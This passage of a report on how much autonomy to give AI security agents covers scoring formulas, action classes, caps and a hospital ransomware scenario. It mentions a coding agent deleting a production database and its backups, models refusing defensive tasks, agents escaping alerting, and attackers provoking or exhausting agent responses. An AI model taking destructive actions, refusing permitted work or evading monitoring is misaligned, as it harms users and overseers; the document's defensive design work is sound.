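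Mohsin and colleagues assign values of A to each level: about 0 for Level 0, 0.2 to 0.4 for Level 1, 0.4 to 0.6 for Level 2, 0.7 to 0.8 for Level 3 and 0.9 to 1.0 for Level 4. They give no values for complexity, risk, trust or the weights, so any worked example has to use invented values.

For example, an agent might block an internet address already known to be malicious. The task is simple (C = 0.1), the risk is low (R = 0.2) and the analysts trust the agent (T = 0.9). With both weights set at 0.5, the first bracket is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the second is 0.1. Their product is 0.015, so A = 0.985, which is Level 4.

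If the agent instead investigates an attack on a previously unknown flaw, with C = 0.9, R = 0.9 and T = 0.2, the bracketed terms are 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.72, so A = 0.28, which is Level 1. Both results agree with the ranges that Mohsin and colleagues suggest, 0.8 to 1.0 for the known address and 0.1 to 0.3 for the unknown flaw.

The formula works badly when a trusted agent is given a dangerous task. The most complex and risky task possible has C and R both at 1. An example could be shutting down a port's control systems during an attack unlike any the team has seen. With the same weights and trust of 0.9, the brackets are 1 and 0.1, so A = 0.9. This puts the task at Level 4, where people only audit and set policy.

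The problem extends beyond this extreme case. If the two weights add up to 1 or less, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so A can't be lower than T. An agent with trust of 0.7 therefore scores at least 0.7, the bottom of Level 3, on every task. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because perfect trust makes the second bracket zero and A equal to 1 whatever the risk. High trust offsets severity in this formula, even though a good record makes a mistake less likely but doesn't reduce its consequences.

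In Mohsin and colleagues' formula, low trust has too little effect on easy tasks. An agent that nobody trusts at all (T = 0) still scores 0.85 for blocking the known address, because the low risk makes up for the lack of trust. Yet their table requires high trust before that task is delegated, which is sensible.

The formula can also produce scores outside its 0-to-1 scale, because λ1 and λ2 don't have to add up to 1. If both weights are 1, the task is the hardest and riskiest possible, and there is no trust in the agent, then A = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Making the weights add up to 1 would prevent this. The score ranges for the levels also have gaps. If trust in the agent investigating the unknown flaw rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its score becomes 0.64, which falls between Levels 2 and 3.

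Trust has a formula as well:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E is how well the AI explains itself, P is its past performance and U is its uncertainty. Here the weights do add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent with perfect explanations and no uncertainty reaches T = 0.8 with a performance score of only 0.4. If the uncertainty figure comes from the agent itself, an agent that is confidently wrong, or that an attacker has hijacked, will raise its own autonomy.

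Mohsin and colleagues tried out their wider framework in war games on a simulated port network, with an AI assistant called CyberAlly. At first, analysts checked everything it produced, then gave it more freedom as it proved accurate. The researchers report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes in some of the attacks. The result is encouraging for an assistant whose autonomy people adjust by task, but it doesn't test the formula, because the paper gives no scores for complexity, risk or trust in the exercise.

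An organisation could fix the main fault by keeping any action that could stop a critical service at Level 2, however trusted the agent is or how good its record. This matches the agencies' demand for prior approval of high-impact actions. But this limit would then decide the most dangerous cases without the formula. The formula would help only with the rest, where a short discussion between the SOC and the system's owner would probably work just as well.

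### Human involvement is more than the remainder

Mohsin and colleagues define human involvement, H, as 1 − A, so any increase in the agent's autonomy, A, reduces human involvement by the same amount. At A = 0.985, H is only 0.015.

The phishing agent may have the same autonomy score, and so the same H, in two companies at the moment it removes a message, even though people are far more involved in the first company than in the second. In both, the agent clears mailboxes at night without asking anyone. In the first, the head of email security has limited it to fifty mailboxes per message, an analyst watches and can halt it, and a colleague checks every removal in the morning. In the second, somebody switched the agent on in March and has not looked at it since.

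Equating an agent's need for permission with human involvement can also overstate how involved the human is. An analyst who approves five hundred proposals an hour without reading them would appear heavily involved, because the agent does nothing without permission.

The equation roughly measures how often a person must approve an action beforehand. People can also set limits in advance, watch and intervene during the work, and audit it later. None of these controls has to shrink as the agent gains autonomy, and some have to grow. For his Level 4, Reavis asks for continuous monitoring, possibly around the clock, a way to shut the agent down quickly, and executives who formally accept the risk. An agent that waits for approval of every action needs much less of this. Mohsin and colleagues' own Level 4 includes analysts who audit decisions and set policy, which is hard to reconcile with a value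 of H near zero.

Researchers on automation have criticised one-dimensional scales because they can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. Parasuraman and colleagues had already observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A SOC that moves an agent from L2 to L3 will save analysts' time on approvals, but it should allow time for them to set limits and examine the agent's logs. A small team that considers only the time saved may find that it has assigned nobody to these tasks.

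### What a level settles

A well-defined level specifies whether a person has to act before each of the agent's actions, when the agent reaches a limit, or after the work is done. This is worth agreeing on in advance because an analyst in the middle of an incident needs to know whether the agent is waiting for an answer.

An agent's level of autonomy doesn't settle how dangerous it is. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. That is reasonable, other things being equal, but an agent that summarises public threat reports at L4 can do less harm than one that wipes servers at L2 after a hurried approval. Reavis accepts that autonomy alone does not determine risk. Feng and colleagues say that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to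 do something dangerous may be about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

An autonomy level also gives little information about an agent's authority. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything. How much damage an action could do and how easily it could be undone therefore need a separate assessment.

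An agent may not operate at its stated level. *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a talk about security products, criticises vendors for using "autonomous" to describe tools that still need a person for every action. It is more dangerous to describe an agent as supervised when it can still act on its own through a permission that nobody remembered to remove. Reavis does not say what evidence an auditor should ask for.

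Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level of autonomy by the least human involvement it needs to reach a chosen success rate. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help, then adds approvals, advice and closer collaboration in turn until the agent reaches that rate. However, an agent may fail without help because its designers made it wait for permission or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. A defender can check more directly whether an agent waits for permission by giving it a task that should require approval, withholding the approval, and seeing whether it acts anyway.

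An organisation that uses levels should therefore name the scale and write the conditions beside the number. An analyst can't tell from "Level 3 for containment" what the agent may do by itself. In Zeltser's example of an L3 limit, the agent may isolate up to five workstations by itself when a detection has high confidence. An analyst can apply that limit without knowing any scale, and can tell that isolating a sixth workstation needs a person's decision.

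## Sorting actions by the damage of a mistake and how easily it is undone

An agent that handles phishing may search a mailbox, quarantine a message, write to a supplier and purge a folder within a minute. A mistaken search wastes a few seconds, while a mistaken purge can destroy the only copy of a contract. If the organisation gives the whole agent one level of autonomy, either an analyst has to approve every search or the agent can purge mail unsupervised. The organisation can avoid both problems by setting a level for each kind of action, which requires sorting the actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

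### Five classes of action

Zeltser's matrix has five classes. They apply to any agent, but the examples here come from security work.

| Class | What the agent does | Example | What a mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks up data | Searching login records | Nothing changes, though broad access can expose sensitive data |
| Write | Changes something that it can change back itself | Isolating a laptop, disabling an account | Disruption until somebody notices and reverses it |
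| Send | Communicates with anyone outside the team that runs it | Emailing a member of staff or a supplier | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Commits money, credits or cloud capacity | Renting computers to analyse a suspicious program | The money may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removes something, or destroys a state that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back | Purging mail, removing a firewall rule | The loss may be permanent |

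A grant is permission to take one class of action at one level of autonomy. The phishing agent might have one grant to read at L4, where people only audit afterwards, and another to delete at L2, where a person approves each action.

Sends and spends are easy to recognise, but telling a write from a delete takes a test. An action is a write if the agent could use its existing authority to reverse every change the action makes in a system, from within that same system. If the agent couldn't reverse one or more of those changes, the action is a delete. Restoring a backup or a quarantined copy doesn't count as reversing a change, because it depends on somebody having saved that copy beforehand.

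This rule prevents a team from relabelling a dangerous action as a write just because it keeps backups. Backups can fail, and they protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent wasn't doing security work, but a security agent with the same access could make the same mistake.

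### Hard cases and combined actions

Under this test, isolating a machine is a write because the agent can reconnect it through the same tool. Quarantining a file is a delete, although it sounds less drastic, because the file leaves its original location and can be restored only from the copy in the quarantine store. Security products usually erase that copy after a set number of days.

Killing a process (stopping a running program) also counts as a delete, because the program can be restarted but whatever it held in memory is lost. That loss hardly matters for a frozen web server, but the memory of a program that an attacker may have planted might contain the only evidence of what it did. An organisation can therefore let an agent restart frozen services on its own but require approval before it kills suspicious programs.

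The suspicious program may also turn out to be legitimate. AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC the case for human response actions* describes an automated tool that killed a supposedly malicious process on a customer's server. The program was process automation software that had run there for months, and the customer considered it too important ever to stop. The next morning, the customer asked why the tool had suddenly flagged it.

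Granting a permission counts as a write because the agent can later withdraw it. But withdrawing it doesn't undo what someone did with it in the meantime. For example, an employee who had access to payroll data for ten minutes may have copied it.

Isolation has the same limitation. Reconnecting a hospital's medication server restores the server, but patients may already have received their medicines late. The test covers only changes inside the system, so a write can do lasting harm elsewhere and a delete can be harmless. The classes are useful for listing an agent's powers, but they can't determine how much autonomy each power should have.

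When an action belongs to more than one class, Zeltser applies the lowest autonomy level among those classes. Suppose an agent may write at L3, which lets it act alone within set limits, but may send only at L2. If one command both disables a supplier's account and emails the supplier, a person has to approve it. If the tool offered the two steps separately, the agent could disable the account without approval.

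By the same principle, a script that reads files, sends email and deletes records needs all three grants. If nobody can predict what the code will do, a person should inspect and approve each run. These approvals would slow down an agent that writes a new script for every investigation, so a team has good reason to give it tested playbooks for routine work.

### Blast radius and reversibility

An organisation has to consider where an action takes effect when setting its level. Disabling a firewall rule in a test laboratory may annoy a few engineers, while disabling one on a live system may cut off customers. An action's *blast radius* is how much damage it could do if it were wrong or if an attacker had hijacked the agent, from inconveniencing one user to halting work across the business. Its *reversibility* is whether somebody can undo it before the harm spreads. Zeltser advises requiring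 a person's approval when the damage could spread faster than anyone could undo it.

An action that looks reversible may be hard to reverse in practice. On 6 February 2025, an employee of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was handling a report of a phishing site on R2, the company's storage service, and accidentally disabled the gateway to R2 for everyone. Every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers found the cause half an hour after the mistake, but the tool they needed to switch the gateway back on depended on R2, so a team with deeper access to the systems had to restore the gateway.

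Cloudflare lost no stored data, but the employee was able to take down a whole service while handling a complaint about one site. Cloudflare then blocked the tool from disabling products in the company's own accounts. It also began work on a rule requiring a second person to approve any unusual decision to disable a product. The block on internal accounts would restrain an agent just as well as an employee, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

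People's reactions to an automated mistake can also be harder to undo than the mistake itself. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft updated its Defender antivirus software to detect certificates connected with a security incident at DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates. The new rule was too broad, and on some machines Defender removed legitimate DigiCert root certificates, which Windows relies on to decide what to trust. Hanspal (2026), writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, says the removed certificates should return automatically with the corrected update. But Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that some organisations had already mistaken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems.

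Making an action easier to reverse can make it safer to delegate. If the phishing agent permanently purges messages, a person should approve each removal. The organisation could instead revoke the agent's permission to purge and have it move messages to a quarantine for thirty days. An administrator could then restore any message the agent removed by mistake, and the agent could handle routine removals alone. The organisation would still count these removals as deletes and record the quarantine as the safeguard.

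The quarantine helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the agent removes an invitation to tender and the company misses the Friday deadline, the company gains little from recovering the message on Monday. Telling recipients when the agent removes a message would make such losses less likely. The agent also reads mail from strangers, who may attempt prompt injection, so it still needs limits on what it can remove.

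Firewall rules allow a similar two-step arrangement. In one of Zeltser's sample entries, an agent may turn off rules that have been unused for 90 days, but an engineer approves each permanent removal. If turning off a rule breaks an application, someone can turn the rule back on.

### When acting at once beats waiting

Blast radius and reversibility, like the agencies' criteria, leave out the harm of waiting. A simple calculation can weigh that harm against the cost of a wrong action. The amounts are invented for illustration and could be in any currency.

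Suppose an agent has detected an intrusion and could isolate the machine now or wait for a human reviewer's approval. Let p be the chance that the detection is right. Let D be the extra damage an intruder would do during the wait, and F the damage from isolating the machine by mistake. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly.

If the agent acts at once, it causes a loss only when the detection is wrong, which has a chance of 1 − p. The expected cost is:

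(1 − p) × F

If the agent waits, the reviewer stops every wrong action, so the only loss is the damage from delaying a right one. The expected cost is:

p × D

Acting at once is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × D. Rearranged, that gives:

p > F / (F + D)

For an ordinary laptop, a mistaken isolation might cost 200 in lost work, while a delay might let an intruder do 20,000 of further damage. Isolating at once has the lower expected cost if the chance that the detection is right exceeds 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. At a 5% chance, acting at once has an expected cost of 190, compared with 1,000 for waiting.

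For a hospital medication server, a mistaken isolation might cost 400,000 and a delay 100,000, so the threshold for acting at once is 400,000 / 500,000, or 80%. At a 70% chance of being right, acting at once has an expected cost of 120,000 and waiting 70,000. With the same evidence, the agent should therefore isolate the laptop without asking but ask before isolating the server.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer lets through half of the wrong actions, waiting prevents only half of their cost. The expected cost of waiting becomes p × D + (1 − p) × F/2, and F/2 replaces F in the threshold:

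p > (F/2) / (F/2 + D)

For the medication server, that is 200,000 / 300,000, or about 67%. At a 70% chance of being right, waiting now costs 130,000, so acting at once becomes the better choice. A poor reviewer strengthens the case for autonomy because waiting for the review achieves less. But the hospital would do better to improve the review than to give the agent more autonomy, since waiting for a perfect reviewer would cost only 70,000.

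The hospital can also change the other amounts. If a faster on-call reviewer cuts D to 25,000, the threshold with perfect review rises from 80% to about 94%. Alternatively, the agent could start with a smaller step, such as blocking the server's internet connections while keeping it available to the wards. Suppose this step costs 20,000 when it is wrong and prevents 80,000 of the damage from delay when it is right. Its threshold is then 20%, so the agent could take it without approval and ask a person about full isolation.

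### Confidence that doesn't match the record

The formula needs the true chance that a detection is right, but an agent can supply only an estimate. When a well-calibrated agent reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly. This training doesn't teach the models to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge, so their stated confidence may be a poor guide to the true chance.

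Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence about the medication server, but such detections are right only 60% of the time. The agent isolates the server because its reported confidence is above the 80% threshold, at an expected cost of 160,000. Waiting for a perfect reviewer would have cost 60,000. The same overconfidence wouldn't change the decision for the laptop, because 60% and 90% are both far above its 1% threshold.

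Calibration therefore matters most on the machines where it is hardest to check. A large company may investigate hundreds of suspicious laptops in a year, enough to compare the agent's confidence with what the investigations found. A hospital may see too few real intrusions on its medication servers in a decade to make that comparison, which is a good reason to require approval for actions on those servers even when the agent's reported confidence exceeds the threshold.

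### One error on many machines

The formula also treats each action as separate. An agent that followed the 1% threshold exactly could isolate up to 99 healthy laptops for every infected one. A company might tolerate that if only a few laptops were offline at a time. If a faulty detection rule made the agent isolate 5,000 laptops in one morning, the cost would probably be well over 5,000 times 200, because the help desk couldn't keep up and employees without laptops couldn't cover for each other.

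The failure of CrowdStrike's Falcon security software on 19 July 2024 shows how far one error in defensive software can spread, although it didn't involve an AI agent or a decision to contain an attack. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can block malicious software early in start-up. An error there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike had sent out a file of new detection rules. Falcon was designed for these rules to use 21 inputs, but its code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read data that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's tests had also accepted any value for the 21st input, and the program that checked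 new rules was written on the assumption that all 21 were available.

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of machines the file reached at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed machines, so somebody had to work on each one directly, which took many organisations hours or days.

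*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data. Of the 1,098 affected services examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The researchers measured whether each hospital's systems responded over the internet, so they could not tell whether any patient was harmed.

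CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules didn't go through the same stages because CrowdStrike wanted customers to get them quickly as threats changed. Since the failure, the company has sent new rules to a small group of machines first and then to progressively larger groups, with checks in between. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

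A staged process protects only the changes that go through it, so an agent with two ways to make a change needs limits on both. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually changing its web firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a separate system that updated every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic suffered failures for around 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) acknowledges that it hadn't finished the improvements that followed a similar outage on 18 November.

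Automated protections can also set one another off. Over a weekend in April 2025, administrators found employees locked out of accounts on Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. The service had flagged their passwords as leaked, although they weren't used elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. Microsoft said it had mistakenly recorded some users' login tokens and cancelled them as a precaution, which set off false alerts, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users*.

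Many administrators instead blamed a new Microsoft feature that revokes leaked credentials. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), one administrator describes finding that Microsoft had added the feature to his organisation's account that same weekend. It is unclear how much each cause contributed, but in both explanations a step meant to protect users locked them out.

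Hurried defensive work may also have contributed to more recent outages. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, says preparations for AI-driven attacks probably explain some of the major outages in November 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *Sophos CEO On Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks*). This is a security vendor's opinion, and investigators haven't established it as the cause.

Conventional automation or people caused the defensive failures described here. The cases are good evidence of how widely a privileged defensive action can spread, but not of how often an AI agent would choose the wrong action.

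### Caps on each incident

A cap limits the damage even when nobody knows how reliable the agent is. Zeltser, for example, limits the agent to five workstations per incident and requires approval for any server. At 200 per laptop, a false alarm would then cost about 1,000 before somebody had to look at it.

The cap can delay the response to a real attack. If ransomware reaches 50 laptops, the agent can isolate five but has to ask about the other 45. At a loss of 20,000 per laptop, the delay could cost 900,000. An agent that reaches its cap should call the responsible person immediately. A team that can answer within two minutes can set a lower cap than one whose only analyst is asleep.

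As well as a cap on isolations per incident, the team needs a limit on the total per hour across all incidents. With only the per-incident cap, a faulty rule that created a thousand separate incidents could lead an agent to isolate five laptops in each, disconnecting 5,000 in total.

### Responses that an attacker provokes

An attacker may cause a harmful response on purpose. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that crafted inputs can make an AI system misclassify what it sees and respond dangerously. The guidance gives no real case involving a defensive agent, but older security controls have a similar weakness. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out.

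An intruder who wants to take the medication server offline but can't fully break into it might still manage to place a file there that looks like known ransomware. If the hospital's agent always isolates a server when it finds such a file, it will take the medication server offline for the intruder. The agent's past accuracy is not a reliable way to predict whether it will be right in this case, because the intruder chose what it would find and when.

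The formula can fail even when the detection is right. An intruder who has reached the server may want the defender to isolate it. F is then the damage the intruder hopes to cause, and causing it may take very little effort.

The hospital can list machines and accounts that the agent may not disable without approval. The list should include the medication servers and the accounts of the people who would have to repair the damage. For other machines, the agent should act alone only on evidence that is hard to forge. The hospital can also cap the number of laptops the agent may disconnect at five, so that an attacker who fools the agent can disconnect no more than that.

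However, an attacker who knows about the cap might try to exhaust it. Five false alarms on unimportant laptops could use up an hourly limit just before the real attack, and the agent would then have to wait for approval when speed matters most. A SOC should therefore treat an exhausted cap as a possible sign of attack, and the analyst on duty should be able to raise the cap within minutes.

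## Dividing the work between agents and human defenders

Sorting actions by blast radius and reversibility helps an organisation set limits on an agent, but during an incident someone also has to make decisions that no list of technical actions covers, such as whether a hospital ward can manage without its medication system and what to tell the public.

In this invented example, ransomware hits a hospital that has one security analyst on call at night and an AI agent that handles the alerts. The security operations centre (SOC) and the owners of the hospital's systems agreed on the agent's permissions in advance.

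### From the first alert to the public statement

At 02:00 the EDR tool reports that a laptop in the outpatient booking office has run a hidden script and deleted its backup copies. The agent triages this alert along with about two hundred others in the queue. It may pass any alert to the on-call analyst without asking permission, but it may close one only when it has found evidence of a harmless cause, such as scheduled IT maintenance.

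Closing an alert needs stronger evidence than escalating it because nobody may look at a closed alert again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built in five common ways on 1,247 recorded alerts. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts, and even the best design dismissed 91 of those (40.4%). Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. In one design, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

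Having an agent review its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The researchers then divided the job among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, and a third challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. The fourth makes the decision, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This arrangement missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

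The main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so current models may do better even in the simple designs. However, 220 of the attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for weaknesses, which is much less subtle than an intruder using a stolen account. *SIR-Bench* (2026) covers a wider set of incidents. Its agent caught 461 of 475 real attacks and wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. *SIR-Bench* reports that tier 2 analysts typically catch 85–90% of attacks under time pressure, but that range comes from general operational data, not from analysts who worked the same cases. At the hospital, alerts that arrive at 02:00 would go unread until morning without the agent.

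The agent escalates the booking-office alert, which wakes the analyst, and starts searching the logs without waiting for her. Searches change nothing, so they need no approval. By 02:06 it has found the same script on seven laptops and seen that an administrator's account logged in to the medication server from one of them.

Current agents are good at following a lead like this. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave recent models 31 questions about two recorded intrusions, one involving ransomware. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The models had some help, since 23 of the questions came with background from earlier ones. The data has also been public for years, and some models could answer questions without looking at the logs. Refusals affected five of Claude Fable 5's 93 attempts, although the task was purely defensive. A hospital that relies on an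 agent at night should therefore have a second model ready, or an analyst who can run the searches by hand.

Agents have done worse without a lead. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models raw Windows logs and asked them to find the malicious events without hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 46%, and every model missed whole categories of attack, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Simbian, a security vendor, ran the test, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. The result is still a reason for the analyst to read the agent's list of searches, including those that found nothing, and decide whether the agent has looked widely enough.

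The agent is authorised to isolate up to five office laptops per incident. It immediately isolates five of the seven laptops involved and asks the analyst about the remaining two. She approves isolating one right away. The other is at a nurses' station, so she phones the ward before isolating it.

At 02:10 the agent recommends disabling the administrator's account. It lists what else depends on the account, including the overnight backup and the transfer of laboratory results. The analyst has to approve this step because the hospital may need the administrator to repair the damage. She calls him at home, and he says he hasn't logged in since the afternoon. She could not have confirmed that from the logs, because a login by an intruder with his password looks much like one of his own. She approves the action, and a playbook disables the account and ends its open sessions.

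Deciding what to do about the medication server is harder. The agent blocks the server's internet connection, which it is allowed to do by itself. Shutting the server down would stop the intruder from encrypting it, but nurses would have to give medicines from paper charts. The agent can report how far the intruder got and when the last good backup ran, but it has no information that two wards are short of staff tonight. Even if it did, somebody would have to weigh a risk to tonight's patients against a risk to many more patients if the hospital lost the server for weeks. The hospital has given that decision to the clinical director on duty, with advice from the incident commander. She gives the wards ten minutes to print their charts and then orders the shutdown.

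While the wards print, the agent copies the server's memory, which the shutdown will erase, and saves the logs to storage that it can't alter. Tired people easily forget this work, and it does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so the agent does it without asking. If the copying runs late, the incident commander decides whether the shutdown should wait for it. The hospital's lawyer later decides how long to keep the evidence and who may see it. The agent's own records are part of that evidence, so the agent shouldn't choose which of them to keep.

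Restoration begins at 07:00. The agent checks the backups for the intruder's files and suggests which copies to use. Once the analyst has released a laptop for wiping, the agent can rebuild it from the hospital's standard installation. Hospital managers decide which clinical services return first. The head of security decides when the network is clean enough to reconnect the medication server. That decision requires checking whether the intruder left another way in, and agents have done badly at this kind of open-ended search.

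The hospital may also have to notify regulators. The agent can draft a timeline and list the patient records that the intruder opened. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool for incident reports and instructed it to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing missing details. This is a good rule for notifications too, because a plausible invention could mislead a regulator. The hospital's data protection officer decides whether the law requires a notification and, if so, signs it.

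By late morning, staff have found a ransom note on a file server. The agent estimates how long recovery would take without the attackers' key, but it is not allowed to contact the attackers. The board hears from lawyers and the police, then decides whether to pay. Paying would use the hospital's money, might fund further crime and might be illegal, depending on who the attackers are.

At 16:00 the hospital publishes a statement. An early draft said that no patient data had left the network. The agent compared the draft with the timeline and pointed out that the logs for one server had a forty-minute gap. The communications team changed the sentence, and the chief executive approved the final text.

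### Finding flaws and fixing them

Between incidents, the hospital can use agents to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a month in which teams from nine British government organisations scanned their public code with frontier models. The teams made 407 findings, including critical flaws that could have let attackers bypass logins or run their own code. Some of the flaws were already known. The models cost £13,000 to run, about £32 per finding, excluding the wages of the people who checked the results.

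Other British evidence supports this. AISI tried several models on its own cloud systems, and every model found weaknesses worth patching. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

People still did much of the work in the government pilot. One team passed each code repository through six AI agents that challenged one another's conclusions. A team member then checked every line and removed the false alarms before escalating anything. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that finding flaws isn't the same as fixing them. The agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and confirmed flaws still had to go through the usual patching process.

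Fixing a flaw involves separate decisions about what the patch should contain and when to deploy it. If an agent finds a flaw in the hospital's appointment website, it can write a patch on a copy of the code, test it and explain the change. A bad patch at this stage wastes only a reviewer's time, but deploying a patch changes a website that patients are using. A developer should therefore review the patch, and the website's owner should choose when to deploy it, because the owner knows, for example, that most patients book on Monday mornings.

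The hospital needs to set separate permissions for proposing a patch and deploying it, and to check that its tools keep them separate. Many organisations automatically deploy every change to the main copy of their code. In that setup, an agent that can edit the main copy can deploy a patch just by saving it, even if it only has permission to propose one.

The hospital can still expand the agent's deployment rights. It might let the agent install patches by itself on test machines, then on small groups of office laptops, with an automatic return to the old version if something fails. For clinical systems, the owner would approve each deployment. But a week's wait for approval gives attackers time to exploit a known flaw, and AI may be making that wait riskier by helping them work faster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview was a real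 advance in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

An agent that looks for flaws needs limits too, because its results would be useful to an attacker. The NCSC recommends limiting such an agent's access, ideally to test or development systems, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. The hospital shouldn't rely on its alarms to detect an agent that exceeds its limits. In AISI's exercise, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity.

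### Hunting for intruders and changing detection rules

When analysts hunt for intruders outside an incident, an agent may search the logs as freely as during one. The weak results on unguided hunting suggest that an experienced analyst should choose what to look for, and should not treat an agent's failure to find an intruder as proof that there isn't one. An agent can still help by running searches that analysts don't have time for.

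Agents are better at turning a report about an attack into a rule that detects it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafted rules for cloud services with 92% precision (the share of its output that was correct) and 98% recall (the share of the correct answers it found). *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, sets a more realistic test, in which an agent reads a threat report, explores the available logs and writes a rule that must detect a simulated attack. In Microsoft's published results, Claude models took the top three places, scoring 0.624 to 0.685. Microsoft later reported a substantial improvement with Claude Mythos Preview.

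An agent can draft rules and test them on old logs without approval. It could also activate a rule that only produces alerts, as long as the SOC limits the number of alerts. An engineer should approve any rule that blocks or removes something, since a bad one can disable thousands of machines.

The risk of turning off a noisy rule is harder to see, because nobody gets an alert about an attack that the SOC no longer detects. An attacker could create the noise on purpose by setting off the same false alarm every night until the agent suggests suppressing it. An engineer should approve these changes too, and give each one an expiry date.

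### How working teams divide the work

Three field studies give some idea of how analysts use AI in practice. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. In 31% of the queries, they wanted help with commands, typically to find out what a suspicious one did. Another 22% concerned writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% concerned code. The analysts asked for a direct answer in only 4% of queries, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh and colleagues concluded that the analysts used AI to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves.

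The set-up encouraged that division. GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems, and the analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. It could not have isolated a laptop, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have let it do so. Use was also voluntary and very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a larger role. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI companion based on what they learned. The companion investigates an alert by itself, using read-only tools, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts eventually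 filed on 108 tickets.

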